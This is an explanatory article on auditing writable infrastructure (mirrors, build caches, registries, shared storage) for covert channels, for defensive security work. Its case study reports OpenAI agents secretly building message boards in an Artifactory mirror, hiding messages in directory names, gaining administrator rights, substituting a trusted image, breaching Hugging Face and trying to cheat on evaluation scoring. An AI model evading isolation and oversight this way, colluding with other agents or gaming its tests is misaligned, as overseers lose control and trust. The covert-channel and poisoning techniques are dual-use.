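# Auditing the writable components of machine-learning and software infrastructure

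## How a cache or a shared volume becomes a channel

Organisations that build software or train machine-learning models run many separate jobs, or workloads, on shared infrastructure. A workload might be a build that turns source code into a program, a training run, or an AI agent in a sandbox (an environment that restricts what its code can reach). Operators often want to keep workloads apart, because one handles secrets or another runs code that nobody has vetted, so they block network traffic between them and give each its own disk. But the workloads still share the background services that fetch, copy and store files. A workload that can change what one of these services holds can leave data there for another workload to find.

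A writable component is any part of the infrastructure whose state a workload can change, even if it wasn't built to store data. Auditing these components means finding them, working out who can write to and read from each one, and checking whether anyone looks at what is written. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI left notes for one another in a shared package repository, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), though engineers mostly think of such components as background infrastructure.

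### The components and why they accept writes

Most programs depend on packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish on public servers. A package mirror is an internal server that fetches packages from outside and keeps copies, so that local workloads don't need their own internet connection. JFrog's *Remote Repositories* explains that Artifactory, the company's product of this kind, fetches and stores a package only when a client first requests it, which is why JFrog prefers the word "proxy" to "mirror". By default, Artifactory keeps the copy indefinitely. It also stores a "not found" answer to a failed request, by default for 1,800 seconds.

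A build cache lets builds avoid repeating work. Bazel, a build tool, splits a build into steps called actions and computes a hash, or short fingerprint, for each. According to Bazel's documentation, the tool looks for each action's result in the cache. If the result is there, Bazel downloads it. Otherwise, it runs the action and uploads the output for later builds. The cache also stores any text the action printed. The server can be very simple because it only has to store and return opaque bytes.

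A container registry stores container images, which package a program with the files it needs to run. Developers push images to it and clusters pull them. A registry can also mirror a public one. Docker describes a mirror that pulls an image from the public Docker Hub when it is first requested, stores it, and answers later requests from its own copy. Docker warns that if the administrator gives the mirror a Docker Hub login, the private images that login can access also become available to those who can read from the mirror.

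A shared volume is disk space that several machines attach at the same time and use as ordinary folders. A training run may read its data from a shared volume and save checkpoints to it, which are snapshots the run can restart from after a crash. An object store keeps files under names and serves them over the network, and the other components often use one for storage. Bazel's build cache can be kept in Google's object store, but Bazel's documentation warns that anyone who holds the key can read and write arbitrary data there.

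A cache or mirror is useful only if something can write to it. A mirror that stored nothing would fetch the same package again for every job, and a build cache that accepted no uploads would stay empty. But not every workload needs write access. Bazel's documentation suggests that an operator may want to let only the continuous-integration system, the central machines that build and test each change, write to the build cache, and give everyone else read-only access.

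### Two jobs and a download cache

Suppose an operator runs two jobs, A and B, with no network route between them and no disk in common. The only thing either can do beyond its own machine is download packages through the same mirror. Whoever wrote the code for both jobs has fixed a list of twenty obscure packages that nobody else is likely to want. A downloads some of them, and the mirror keeps those. B then checks which packages on the list the mirror already holds, which gives it twenty bits, enough to pick out one of about a million prearranged messages.

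A normal request from B would spoil the message, because the mirror fetches any package it lacks. But Artifactory has a second form of address for packages already in the cache. If the operator leaves it open to B, B can easily check whether a package is cached without triggering a fetch.

A is the writer here, meaning a workload or person that can change the component's state, and B is a reader, meaning one that can observe the change. A never requested a write. Its entries in the cache are side-effect writes, which are state changes caused by an operation meant for something else. JFrog states that nobody can deploy a new artifact into a remote repository, which is true but doesn't prevent these writes. Reads can also change state. JFrog's *Smart Remote Repositories* mentions that Artifactory keeps download statistics, so a download changes a count that someone else may be able to see.

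A reviewer is the person or monitor whose job is to examine writes. The example has no reviewer, because B only uses the mirror and the administrator only checks that the disk doesn't fill up.

If workload A can write to a cache or shared volume that workload B reads, A can pass information or code to B even though the design meant to keep them apart. How much this unintended channel matters depends on how far the operator trusts each workload to behave. Untrusted code is at the bottom of that scale, and the release process, which produces what customers install, is near the top.

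### The confinement problem

The question is much older than package mirrors. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. The paper lists ways the program could leak the data, such as writing it to a file that the owner collects later, encoding it in the bill for its services, or varying its load on the machine so that another program can detect the slowdown.

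Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson dismissed that as impractical. He proposed instead that any program it calls must be confined too, unless the customer trusts that program not to leak. When a confined workload calls a package mirror, the operator cannot confine the mirror along with it, because the mirror serves everyone. The operator therefore has to trust the mirror not to pass anything on, even though a cache is designed to pass things on.

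Lampson thought that fairly straightforward techniques could deal with leaks through storage, and that the main difficulty was identifying all the kinds of storage a system has. According to Purdue's course slides, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply took much the same view, that access rules can close the storage channels and that identifying all the objects is difficult but possible. Both were writing about a single computer, and a modern cluster has many more places to check.

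### Overt, covert, and plumbing in between

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) classifies channels by what holds the information. An overt channel uses something people normally view as a data container, such as a file or a buffer. A covert channel uses something they don't normally view that way, such as a file lock, a device-busy flag or the passing of time. (Lampson had used "covert" more narrowly and put storage channels in a separate class.) For overt channels, designers write an access policy and verify that the system enforces it. That policy does not cover covert channels, so someone has to search for them. Kemmerer's matrix helps with this search by showing which operations modify and which reveal each attribute of a shared resource.

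Kemmerer also set minimum conditions for a storage channel: the sender and receiver must have access to the same attribute of a shared resource, the sender must be able to force a change in it, the receiver must be able to detect that change, and the two must have a way to start and stay synchronized. Jobs A and B meet these conditions, using a twenty-first package to signal that the message is complete. UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) describes an equivalent channel in a shared file system. One process creates a file named 0 or 1 and then a file named "send". The other waits for "send", notes which digit exists, and deletes both files to request the next bit. The files can be empty, so a scanner that opened every one would find nothing in them.

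Caches and shared volumes don't fit well into either category, overt or covert. A cache entry is a file, so the channel through it is overt by Kemmerer's test. But nobody treats the cache as a place where people write, so it may well lack the access policy that an overt channel should have. *Multics Technical Bulletin 696*, from the developers of an early time-sharing system, has a description that fits better. It says that a covert channel needs some piece of information that processes can write and read and that has no access label. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, such a channel is typically a side effect of software that works properly.

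Caches and shared volumes differ most from the classic covert channels in capacity. Kemmerer advised estimating how many bits per second a covert channel could carry before deciding whether to block it, add noise or ignore it. The argument for tolerating a slow channel doesn't apply to build caches, because one that takes opaque bytes will accept a whole document in one upload, and the printed text that Bazel stores with each action can be prose.

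Whether a flow breaks a rule depends on what the operator meant to separate. Gligor (1993) points out in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* that one policy may forbid a flow that another authorises, and Kemmerer ignored channels between processes in the same protection domain. An auditor who finds no statement that A and B must stay apart has to get one before calling the mirror a problem.

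Gligor also considered covert channels irrelevant where users set access permissions at their own discretion, because a malicious program there can already leak information through ordinary shared files. Many build clusters work this way, which is a good reason to check plain writes to caches and volumes before examining locks and timing.

### What a write can do

A write can carry a message, as A's downloads did. The writer and reader have to cooperate, because the reader must know where to look and what the signs mean.

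A write can also deliver code or data that another workload will use, with no prior arrangement between the two. A build that links a tampered output from the cache into a program does the damage during its normal operation. Bazel's documentation mentions clearing a cache after someone has poisoned it, and also lists ways bad entries can get in without an attacker. If a source file changes during a build, Bazel might upload an invalid result. And because Bazel does not track compilers installed outside the project's workspace, two users with different compilers can wrongly share each other's outputs.

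A write can also store something for later collection, like the file that Lampson's program left for its owner. The writer and reader may be the same workload at different times. Lampson required a confined program to keep no memory from one call to the next. If an agent is supposed to start each task afresh but finds in the mirror what it saved during the last one, it has a memory that its operator did not give it. Wiping the agent's own disk between tasks would not erase what it saved in the mirror.

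A single file can carry messages, make deliveries and store material at the same time, and an auditor has to ask a different question about each use. For messages, the question is who could notice even a slight change. For deliveries, it is who runs the file or trains on it, and for stored material, it is how long an entry survives.

### Two rules for who may feed whom

Shirey's *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* defines data confidentiality as the property that data reaches only system entities authorised to know it, and data integrity as the property that data has not been changed without authorisation or by accident. Security needs both properties, and there is a classic rule for each.

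The confidentiality rule, which goes by the names of Bell and LaPadula, gives every program and every store a secrecy level. A program may read only at or below its own level and write only at or above it, so secrets never flow down. Ken Biba turned this upside down in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Biba's report proposed several policies, but "the Biba model" usually means the one called strict integrity, as Young, in *Modeling Integrity*, notes. Write *i* for the integrity level, roughly the trust level, of a program *s* or a stored object *o*:

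- *s* may read *o* only if *i*(*s*) ≤ *i*(*o*)
- *s* may write *o* only if *i*(*o*) ≤ *i*(*s*)

Readers should not receive data from less trusted writers, either directly or through intermediate steps. Under this rule, if a program reads one object and then writes another, the second object's trust level is at most the program's, which is at most the first object's. Along a chain of such steps, the level can only stay the same or fall.

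Biba's example was a library routine that programs of every grade, including critical ones, should be able to run but hardly anyone should be able to change. A single security level cannot express both requirements. Package mirrors and build caches pose a similar problem. Suppose job A is untrusted, at integrity level 1, and job B is the release process, at level 2. B can read the cache only if the cache is at level 2 or higher, and A can write to it only if it is at level 1 or lower. No level meets both conditions, so strict integrity forbids the arrangement. If B holds secrets and also writes to the cache, A can read what B wrote, which breaks the confidentiality rule.

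Biba conceded that strict integrity keeps a program from accessing many objects. His report also describes a looser "ring" policy, which lets a program read anything but requires it to validate what it reads, so the protection depends on how good that validation is. A build that compares each download with a checksum fixed beforehand takes a similar approach.

Checking who has access to secrets will not find integrity problems. Purdue's *Integrity* explains that a program can introduce bad information without reading any, whereas it must read a secret to leak it. Gligor describes an accounts-payable program containing malicious code that takes instructions through a covert channel from a less trusted user. The program prints cheques it should not, even if no secret leaks.

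### Permitted, logged, reviewed

People who run infrastructure tend to answer questions about writes by citing permissions or logs, but writes, permissions, logs and review are separate matters.

Access rules may refuse a direct upload to the mirror and still permit a download that creates an entry there. CSF Tools' *SC-4* reproduces a control from the US standards body NIST, under which organisations should prevent "unauthorized and unintended information transfer" through shared resources. The word "unintended" is needed to cover A's downloads, which were all authorised but which the operator did not intend as messages. SC-4 is in NIST's moderate and high baselines but not the low one.

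A log records a write only if somebody chose to log that type of event. The audit (AU) controls in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* have the organisation specify which events it will log and explain why that selection is adequate for investigating incidents afterwards. A side-effect write may well appear in the log under the name of the operation that caused it, such as a download. If many workloads share a login or token, the entry won't show which of them made the write. The stored data may not show this either. Bazel's documentation warns that an operator deleting content from the cache cannot tell which output belongs to which build.

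Review means that a person or monitor examines the write in order to judge it. NIST covers the review of audit records in a separate control, AU-6. In the two-job example, the access rules permit A's downloads and the mirror's log may list every one, but a reviewer would still have to read the log and question why A fetched packages it never installed.

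## The package mirror that became a message board

In May 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving notes for one another on an Artifactory server that the company hosted for them. By July, more than a thousand agents were taking part. Staff noticed the notes at least twice before the server failed on 4 July, but the leaders responsible for the response were not aware of the message board. Within three days of the rebuild, the agents had a new one. Most of the dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, and all times are in UTC.

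### Why sandboxed agents had a mirror

OpenAI trains and tests its models partly by giving them tasks to do on a computer. Each run gets its own container, an isolated environment with a command line, Python and a way to install packages. OpenAI controlled these containers' network access separately. Some runs were supposed to have no internet access, while others could browse through a filtered service called WebCache. Many tasks need packages, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them from Artifactory instead of the public registries, to reduce direct contact with the outside and make installation more reliable.

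Those are the usual reasons for running a mirror. OpenAI also says it set up these controls to address the risks of unauthorised outbound traffic, prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into which model did what on the network. None of these risks involves one container leaving something in the mirror for another to find.

According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account published with the technical report, OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. For a fraction of tasks, it turns on an official tool that lets agents delegate work and talk to each other. An auditor who asked whether two agents without that tool should be able to exchange notes would therefore have been told clearly that they should not.

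The mirror's permissions allowed it anyway. OpenAI had given the agents shared credentials to download packages, and these also let them write files. OpenAI states that the agents built and used the message board "without exploiting a vulnerability". They did exploit flaws in Artifactory for other purposes, such as reaching the internet, but they didn't need to do so to leave a note. A scan for known vulnerabilities would therefore have missed the channel, and no patch would have closed it. Sharing credentials also made it harder for OpenAI to achieve its aim of knowing which model did what.

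An auditor can ask the same four questions at each stage: who could write, who could read, which staff had seen the agents' writes, and whom they told. OpenAI's account supports these answers:

| Date | Who could write | Who could read | Staff who had seen the writes | Whom they told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April: first file | Workloads with the shared credential | The same workloads | None on record | Nobody on record |
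| 12 May: first note | The same | The same; other agents found notes from 13 May | None on record | Nobody on record |
| Late May: first sighting | The same | The same | An internal team | OpenAI does not say |
| 27 June: network alert | The same, some now with administrator rights | The same | Responders | On-call staff, who saw no need to stop the run |
| 5 July: security incident | No agent, once OpenAI took the server offline | Responders, from the preserved storage | Responders, who found unauthorised accounts and repositories | Leaders, to whom the board was not apparent |
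| 8 July: new board | Workloads that could reach the new server, without logging in | The same workloads | None on record until 19 July | Nobody on record until then |

The server had many readers but, as far as anyone has reported, no reviewer.

### The first files and the first note

OpenAI gives two different starting points. The narrative in its technical report begins on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so it tried to make Artifactory fetch outside material. The attempt failed but left a file on the server, so the attempt counts as a side-effect write.

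The table of key events at the end of the same report starts earlier, at 07:59 on 20 April, with what OpenAI describes as the first known case of agents writing an arbitrary file to Artifactory. OpenAI does not explain what the file contained or why the narrative leaves it out. The April date matters more for an audit because it shows that agents were already using their write access 76 days before OpenAI opened a security incident. They may have started even earlier, since OpenAI calls this only the earliest "confirmed" write of 2026 on that server.

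The first message followed at 17:06 on 12 May. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The agent thought this was unlikely to work, according to the reasoning OpenAI published. But on 13 May, other agents probing the server found notes like this one and began adding their own.

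Unlike the two jobs in the earlier example, these agents didn't need a prearranged list of packages, because they wrote in plain English in a place where other agents were already looking around. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found other cases that had started in a similar way. One agent wrote something into shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid or to test how a system behaved. Another agent found it, inferred that other agents were present, and used the same place to communicate. An auditor who finds a workload storing private notes in a shared component has reason to worry about messages too, even if the agent that wrote the notes didn't intend them for others.

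The 12 May note was the first on that Artifactory server, but perhaps not the first anywhere. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents also coordinated on a German wiki. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the wiki board came first and that OpenAI knew about it before the July attack. Mowshowitz's evidence includes visits to the wiki from OpenAI addresses just before activity there stopped. If this inference is right, the company had more warning than its technical report describes.

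### Two sightings

By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information on the board. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board, as well as cases of unauthorized internet access. No human is known to have noticed before then.

OpenAI does not say which team noticed the message board, how it noticed, or whom it told, so what happened next is unclear. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. An auditor would want that reasoning because the remedy depends on it. If the team reported the message board and somebody dismissed it, the problem was judgement, but if the team had nowhere to report it or took it for a curiosity, OpenAI lacked a rule about what to escalate.

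Meanwhile, the board kept growing. On 17 June agents exchanged messages on a second Artifactory server, so anyone who had inspected only the first after the May sighting would have needed to look again. On 26 June agents working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses, used a previously unknown flaw to obtain administrator rights on the first server. Some agents could then create user accounts and install scripts there, as well as leave notes.

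On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a systematic check of which network services respond. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Forty-six days after the first note, the on-call staff responsible for investigating alerts had correctly identified the channel, but they let the run continue. OpenAI does not explain why. The staff may have thought the port sweep was part of the test, since ExploitGym asks models to attack software. The decision they faced may also have been too narrow, because it was about whether to stop one evaluation. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone asked whether the other workloads on the same server were still isolated.

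In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) counts both sightings among the warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI largely accepts this, though its wording varies. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the shorter account published the same day that they "should have".

### The outage and the rebuild

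Late on 4 July, agent activity overloaded the server and it stopped working. An alert followed on 5 July. While restoring the service, responders found a user account and repositories that nobody had authorised, along with scripts and changed settings. They opened a security incident at 19:50, which was 54 days after the first note. OpenAI then took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

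The board was closed only because of a breakdown. Neither the May sighting nor the June alert had led anyone to close it, so it might have run for longer if the agents had written less.

A new server was online by 01:16 on 6 July, less than six hours after the incident began. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the paths that the agents had used to gain administrator rights, and limited the kinds of request they could send. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. This was a fast and reasonable response to the break-in, but fixing the flaw did not address the notes, which the agents had been able to leave without breaking in.

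The new server started out empty, which erased the board. OpenAI calls this a side effect. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware at the time of the board's existence or the significance of the agents' communication. Eight days earlier, the company's responders had described the board in their findings on the port sweep. That information either didn't reach the leaders or reached them in a form that didn't show why it mattered. The flaw had apparently been dealt with, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

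### The board's return

OpenAI records the first write to a new message board at 16:01 on 8 July, about 63 hours after the rebuilt server came online. That gap makes the rebuild look more effective than it was, because the evaluations were paused for much of it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the first agents in their records started at around 21:00 on 7 July, about 19 hours before that first write. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

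This time the agents put their messages in directory names. Earlier they had mostly written text files, which a scan of file contents could have caught. Such a scan would have found nothing in the directories, as with the empty files in the UC Davis example.

The agents no longer had the shared credential, but they did not need it. OpenAI notes that an agent created the message directories without logging in. Wijk and colleagues add that the minimal permissions needed to install packages were enough. The main board was inside the cache of a remote repository. JFrog bars deploying artifacts there, but this evidently did not stop agents from creating directories.

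Artifactory also let the agents notice each other, because it does not hide one user's activity from another. Fetching a package wrote to the cache as a side effect, and these writes were enough to show an agent that others were using the same server and which packages they had fetched. Wijk and colleagues paraphrase a passage of reasoning in which one agent called it important that the cache contained paths other users had fetched.

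The accounts differ slightly on when the new board began. Wijk and colleagues found one small board in use by 17:00 on 8 July and date the main one to about 23:00, when an agent working on an impossible task posted a request for help. That agent had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could create directories and had made several as tests, so OpenAI's 16:01 entry may be one of them. The request for help came about 70 hours after the rebuild.

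Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained during the weeks when the first board was running. OpenAI's findings suggest that the board came back so quickly because wiping the server removed the old notes but not whatever this model had learned about leaving them. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply as training went on.

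### How big it got, and who noticed

Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, or nearly 600 an hour. The agents developed conventions for naming themselves and marking questions and replies, and they split files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to pass along as directory names.

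A reviewer who looked at almost any sample of the cache would have seen that the agents were doing more than installing packages. OpenAI copied the relevant part of the cache on 20 July, and the copy held about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz", the prefix the agents used for messages, so a random sample of 50 names would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one. The other 18.8 million entries did not look like deliberate communication, but the vast majority seemed related to attempts to cheat on tasks.

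The agents also used other parts of Artifactory. They made directories in at least one other cache, wrote in the property fields attached to cache entries, and requested web pages with invented names, which stayed in the cache as messages. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through Artifactory in this period. Wijk and colleagues consider that plausible but did not check it closely. They also found agents exchanging files outside Artifactory, through external services.

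Between 10 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, using previously unknown flaws and login tokens they had found exposed on the internet. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 700 agents from the message board took part, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was to learn how ExploitGym scored its tasks.

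OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the agents' activity until 12:03 on 19 July, almost 11 days after the first write to the new board. Unusual calls to the system that manages identities and permissions triggered the alert. A port sweep had triggered the June alert, and an outage had led to the July incident. OpenAI does not say what led the internal team to the board in May. Nobody has reported an alert triggered by what the agents wrote.

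OpenAI runs monitors that read a model's written reasoning and look for signs of misbehaviour, but it acknowledges that they did not cover these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate comes from a retrospective test, done after OpenAI had tuned the monitors with the incident in mind. The test also concerns the agents' reasoning, so it does not show that anyone would have noticed the entries in the cache.

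### How far the evidence goes

The figures for the July board are fairly reliable. Wijk and colleagues had the copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity from 7 to 13 July.

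But they spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and could analyse only the data that the company gave them. There was far too much data to read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found mistakes in that analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the work. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

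The restriction on scope matters most for an audit. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all of the material dated from 7 July or later. The first notes in May were out of scope, as were OpenAI's own investigation and response. The investigators could establish who wrote to the July board and who read it, but they could not check who inside the company had known about the earlier board. The public has to rely almost entirely on OpenAI's own account of who knew.

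Two other sources suggest that the trouble went beyond a few missed messages. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned top executives months before the attack, and that the executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit in November 2026, alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment. The complaint makes its claims "based on information and belief", but the lawsuit could bring out internal records of who received the May and June findings.

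## Making the inventory of writable components

OpenAI's staff knew they ran an Artifactory server, and a list of the company's servers would probably have included it as a package mirror. An auditor would not have learned from that description that agents could leave messages there.

Most organisations keep an inventory of their systems, called an asset register. Each team enters the systems it owns, so a cache or queue that everyone regards as background infrastructure may be missing. A register also tends to have one line per server, which is too coarse because a server can hold many writable repositories. While cleaning up on 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages.

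An inventory of writable components should therefore start from the workloads. For each kind of workload, the auditor works out what it can reach and what it can change there:

1. List the kinds of workload and the phases each goes through, such as building, running and saving results.
2. For each phase, gather evidence from credentials and access policies, mounted filesystems, network routes, service configuration and observed traffic.
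3. For each component that turns up, list the operations the workload can perform and everything that each operation changes.
4. With the owner's permission, confirm the findings by test writes.
5. Write a record for each component, then compare the records with the asset register and ask the owners about any differences.

The phases matter because a workload's access can change between them. In 2024, the cloud security company Wiz tested Spaces, a Hugging Face service that hosts customers' applications. The customer supplies a recipe, and Hugging Face builds a container image from it and runs the result. Wiz's researchers first ran their own code in the finished application and found that the application was quite isolated. They then ran their code during the build step and found that the build machine had a network connection to an internal container registry, which other customers' builds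 also used. They could read and overwrite every image available there.

An auditor who tested only the running application would have missed the registry. Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal registries and reported that Hugging Face had strengthened its platform. Hugging Face announced at the time that it had also begun using Wiz's security products.

### What each kind of evidence misses

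Credentials and access policies are usually the quickest evidence to collect. The auditor lists every login, key and token a workload holds, including any identity the cloud provider gives to the underlying machine, and looks up what each one permits. But some components can be changed without a credential. Wiz's *SAPwned* (2024) describes tests of SAP AI Core, a service on which customers train and run models. Wiz found six shared file systems that anyone on the service's internal network could read and edit without logging in. They held code and training data, sorted into folders by customer.

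A workload may also be able to get new credentials from another component. On the same SAP network, a server for installing software answered requests from anyone, and its responses included keys with write access to SAP's container registry and Artifactory server. A list of the keys that customers' jobs started with would have omitted them.

Even a complete policy for one service can miss people who have access through another. Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for building and running models, keeps its users' notebooks (documents that mix text with runnable code) in an ordinary file share. According to NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)*, anyone with read and write access to the storage can change the notebooks, whatever their rights in the machine-learning service. The auditor has to check who can write to the storage as well as who has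 a role in the service.

A list of mounted filesystems, taken from inside a running workload, shows which shared volumes the workload has attached and whether it can write to them. The list doesn't usually show object stores, which programs normally reach over the network, and it doesn't show file shares that the workload could attach but hasn't. Wiz found SAP's six file systems by scanning the network.

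A network scan shows which addresses and ports respond. At SAP, a scan would have found very little at first, because a proxy beside each job blocked traffic to the internal network. But SAP's settings allowed a customer's job to run under the proxy's user ID, which was exempt from the block. Researchers who ran a job under that ID could reach the file systems and other services. It makes sense to scan twice, once from inside the workload and once from a machine the filter doesn't cover. Any component that appears only in the second scan depends on the filter for protection.

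Network routes also don't show what a workload can reach through another service. OpenAI's agents had no direct route to the internet, but they reached it through Artifactory.

Service configuration shows which repositories a mirror serves, whether it accepts anonymous requests, and where a job saves its output. But the destination may be a default in the client software that nobody on the team chose. *Pickle in the Middle* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes such a case in Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning service. If a customer uploaded a model without naming a storage bucket, Google's software built a name from the customer's project ID and region. If a bucket with that name already existed, the software used it without checking who owned it.

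Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud, so an outsider who guessed the name of a customer's default bucket and created it first would receive the customer's model, provided the customer had no default bucket in that region yet. Checking the customer's settings would not have revealed this, because they didn't mention a bucket. Google added a random part to the name on 31 March 2026 and an ownership check on 15 April.

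Observing traffic reveals defaults like this one because it shows where the data actually went. Wiz also found the Hugging Face registry this way. But a recording covers only what a workload did while someone was recording. If an agent installs two packages and exits, the recording shows two downloads from the mirror, but not that the mirror would also have accepted a new directory.

### Confirming by test writes

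A test write is the most direct way to find out whether a workload can change a component. The auditor should get permission from the component's owner, run the test from the workload's environment with the workload's credentials, and write a harmless entry marked with a date and a contact name. The entry should have a new name so that it doesn't replace anything. To test whether one customer or job can alter another's data, the auditor should use two accounts or jobs of their own. Wiz did this in a test described below, targeting a request from another of its own accounts.

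Several kinds of request are worth trying. On OpenAI's rebuilt server, an auditor who tested only uploads to the remote cache would have missed the directories, which agents created with a different request, MKCOL. A refusal shows only that one request failed with one credential on one day, so "none found" is a better inventory entry than "none".

### Mirrors, build caches and registries

A package mirror stores copies of packages. Some servers also store "not found" responses and labels attached to entries. Many organisations publish their own packages on the same server, in which case some workloads will have permission to upload directly.

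Build caches store the outputs of build steps, and compiler caches store the result of compiling each source file. The hash that identifies an entry is computed from the step's inputs, so it doesn't verify the output. Nx's *Build Cache Poisoning via Untrusted Pull Requests* explains the consequence for caches kept in storage buckets. Central build machines often build a proposed change before anyone has accepted it. The proposer can tamper with the build tool and leave the source code unchanged, so that the hash matches the official build's. If the proposer's build finishes first, it stores its output under that hash, and the official build reuses that output.

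Nx adds that the build system records only that a valid entry arrived, not which branch or build produced it. Nx sells a hosted cache, so it has an interest in making the alternatives look bad, but the mechanism follows from how such caches work. This mechanism also limits the value of Bazel's suggestion to let only the continuous-integration system write to the cache. If that system also builds outside contributions, the auditor should list those builds as separate writers.

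Container registries accept images and tags, which are readable names that point to particular images. A workload that can move a tag can change what everyone using that name receives, even if it can't alter any image. A registry that keeps copies of images from elsewhere can also end up storing a bad image under a trusted name. From 9 July, OpenAI's agents used a flaw in Artifactory to make it fetch an image from an account they controlled and store it under the name of a trusted evaluation image. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload had fetched or run the image.

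### Shared files, buckets and model stores

Shared filesystems and object buckets accept files of any kind, as well as names, timestamps and labels. They need particular care if a service keeps its own working files in them. Azure Machine Learning used to read the scripts that start each step of a job directly from a storage account. In 2025, Orca Security gave a test user read and write access to that account and nothing else. The user replaced one of the scripts, and Azure ran the replacement at the next scheduled time. Because single sign-on was enabled, as it is by default, the script could act as the person who had created the compute instance. In Orca's test, that person was an owner of the whole cloud subscription, and the test user became one too.

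Microsoft replied that this was intended behaviour, because it treats access to the storage account as equivalent to access to the computing instance. It revised its documentation to make this clearer and changed the service to run jobs from a snapshot of the code, so editing the stored scripts no longer affects existing or scheduled jobs. Orca agrees that customers must secure their own storage but objects that the escalation worked in default, supported setups. Whoever is right, the auditor needs to record that someone with write access to the storage could run code, which both companies accept.

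Model and dataset stores hold trained models and training data, along with their settings and descriptions. A public store can also carry messages. During the July attack, agents put commands in a public Hugging Face dataset. A script on each compromised server fetched the commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset.

An experiment tracker records the settings, scores and output files of training runs so that people can compare them. It typically accepts numbers, run names and free-text notes. Trackers often keep their files in a bucket, which the auditor should list separately. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-2473*, Google's Vertex AI Experiments also had predictable bucket names in versions from 1.21.0 up to, but not including, 1.133.0. This let an outsider create a bucket in advance and run code in another customer's environment. Google has patched this too.

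### When loading a file runs code

Anyone who can write to a model file may also be able to run code on any machine that loads it, if the file uses pickle, Python's standard module for saving objects. Unit 42 explains that pickle saves an object as a simple program that reconstructs it, and that loading the file runs this program.

Pickle can get the instructions for rebuilding an object from a method called `__reduce__`, which typically returns a function to call and the values to give it. Normally, the function creates an empty model and the values fill it in. But pickle doesn't restrict the choice to harmless functions, so whoever writes the file can choose one that runs a system command. The command runs during loading, before the program that opened the file can check what kind of object it received.

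Pickle is easy to overlook because files that use it have many different extensions. The machine-learning library PyTorch embeds pickle files inside its own format. Another library, scikit-learn, uses pickle directly or through a wrapper called joblib. The Safetensors format avoids pickle by storing only the model's numbers and a description of their layout. A program can also restrict which functions pickle may call, so the auditor needs to know how each program loads a file as well as the file's format.

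An attacker may need very little time to exploit the Vertex AI weakness. In Unit 42's test, a program watching the outsider's bucket replaced the uploaded model about 1.4 seconds after it arrived, and Google's service read the replacement about a second later. When the customer put the model into use, the loading step ran the outsider's code and sent out a login token. Unit 42 could use that token to read the customer's other deployed models.

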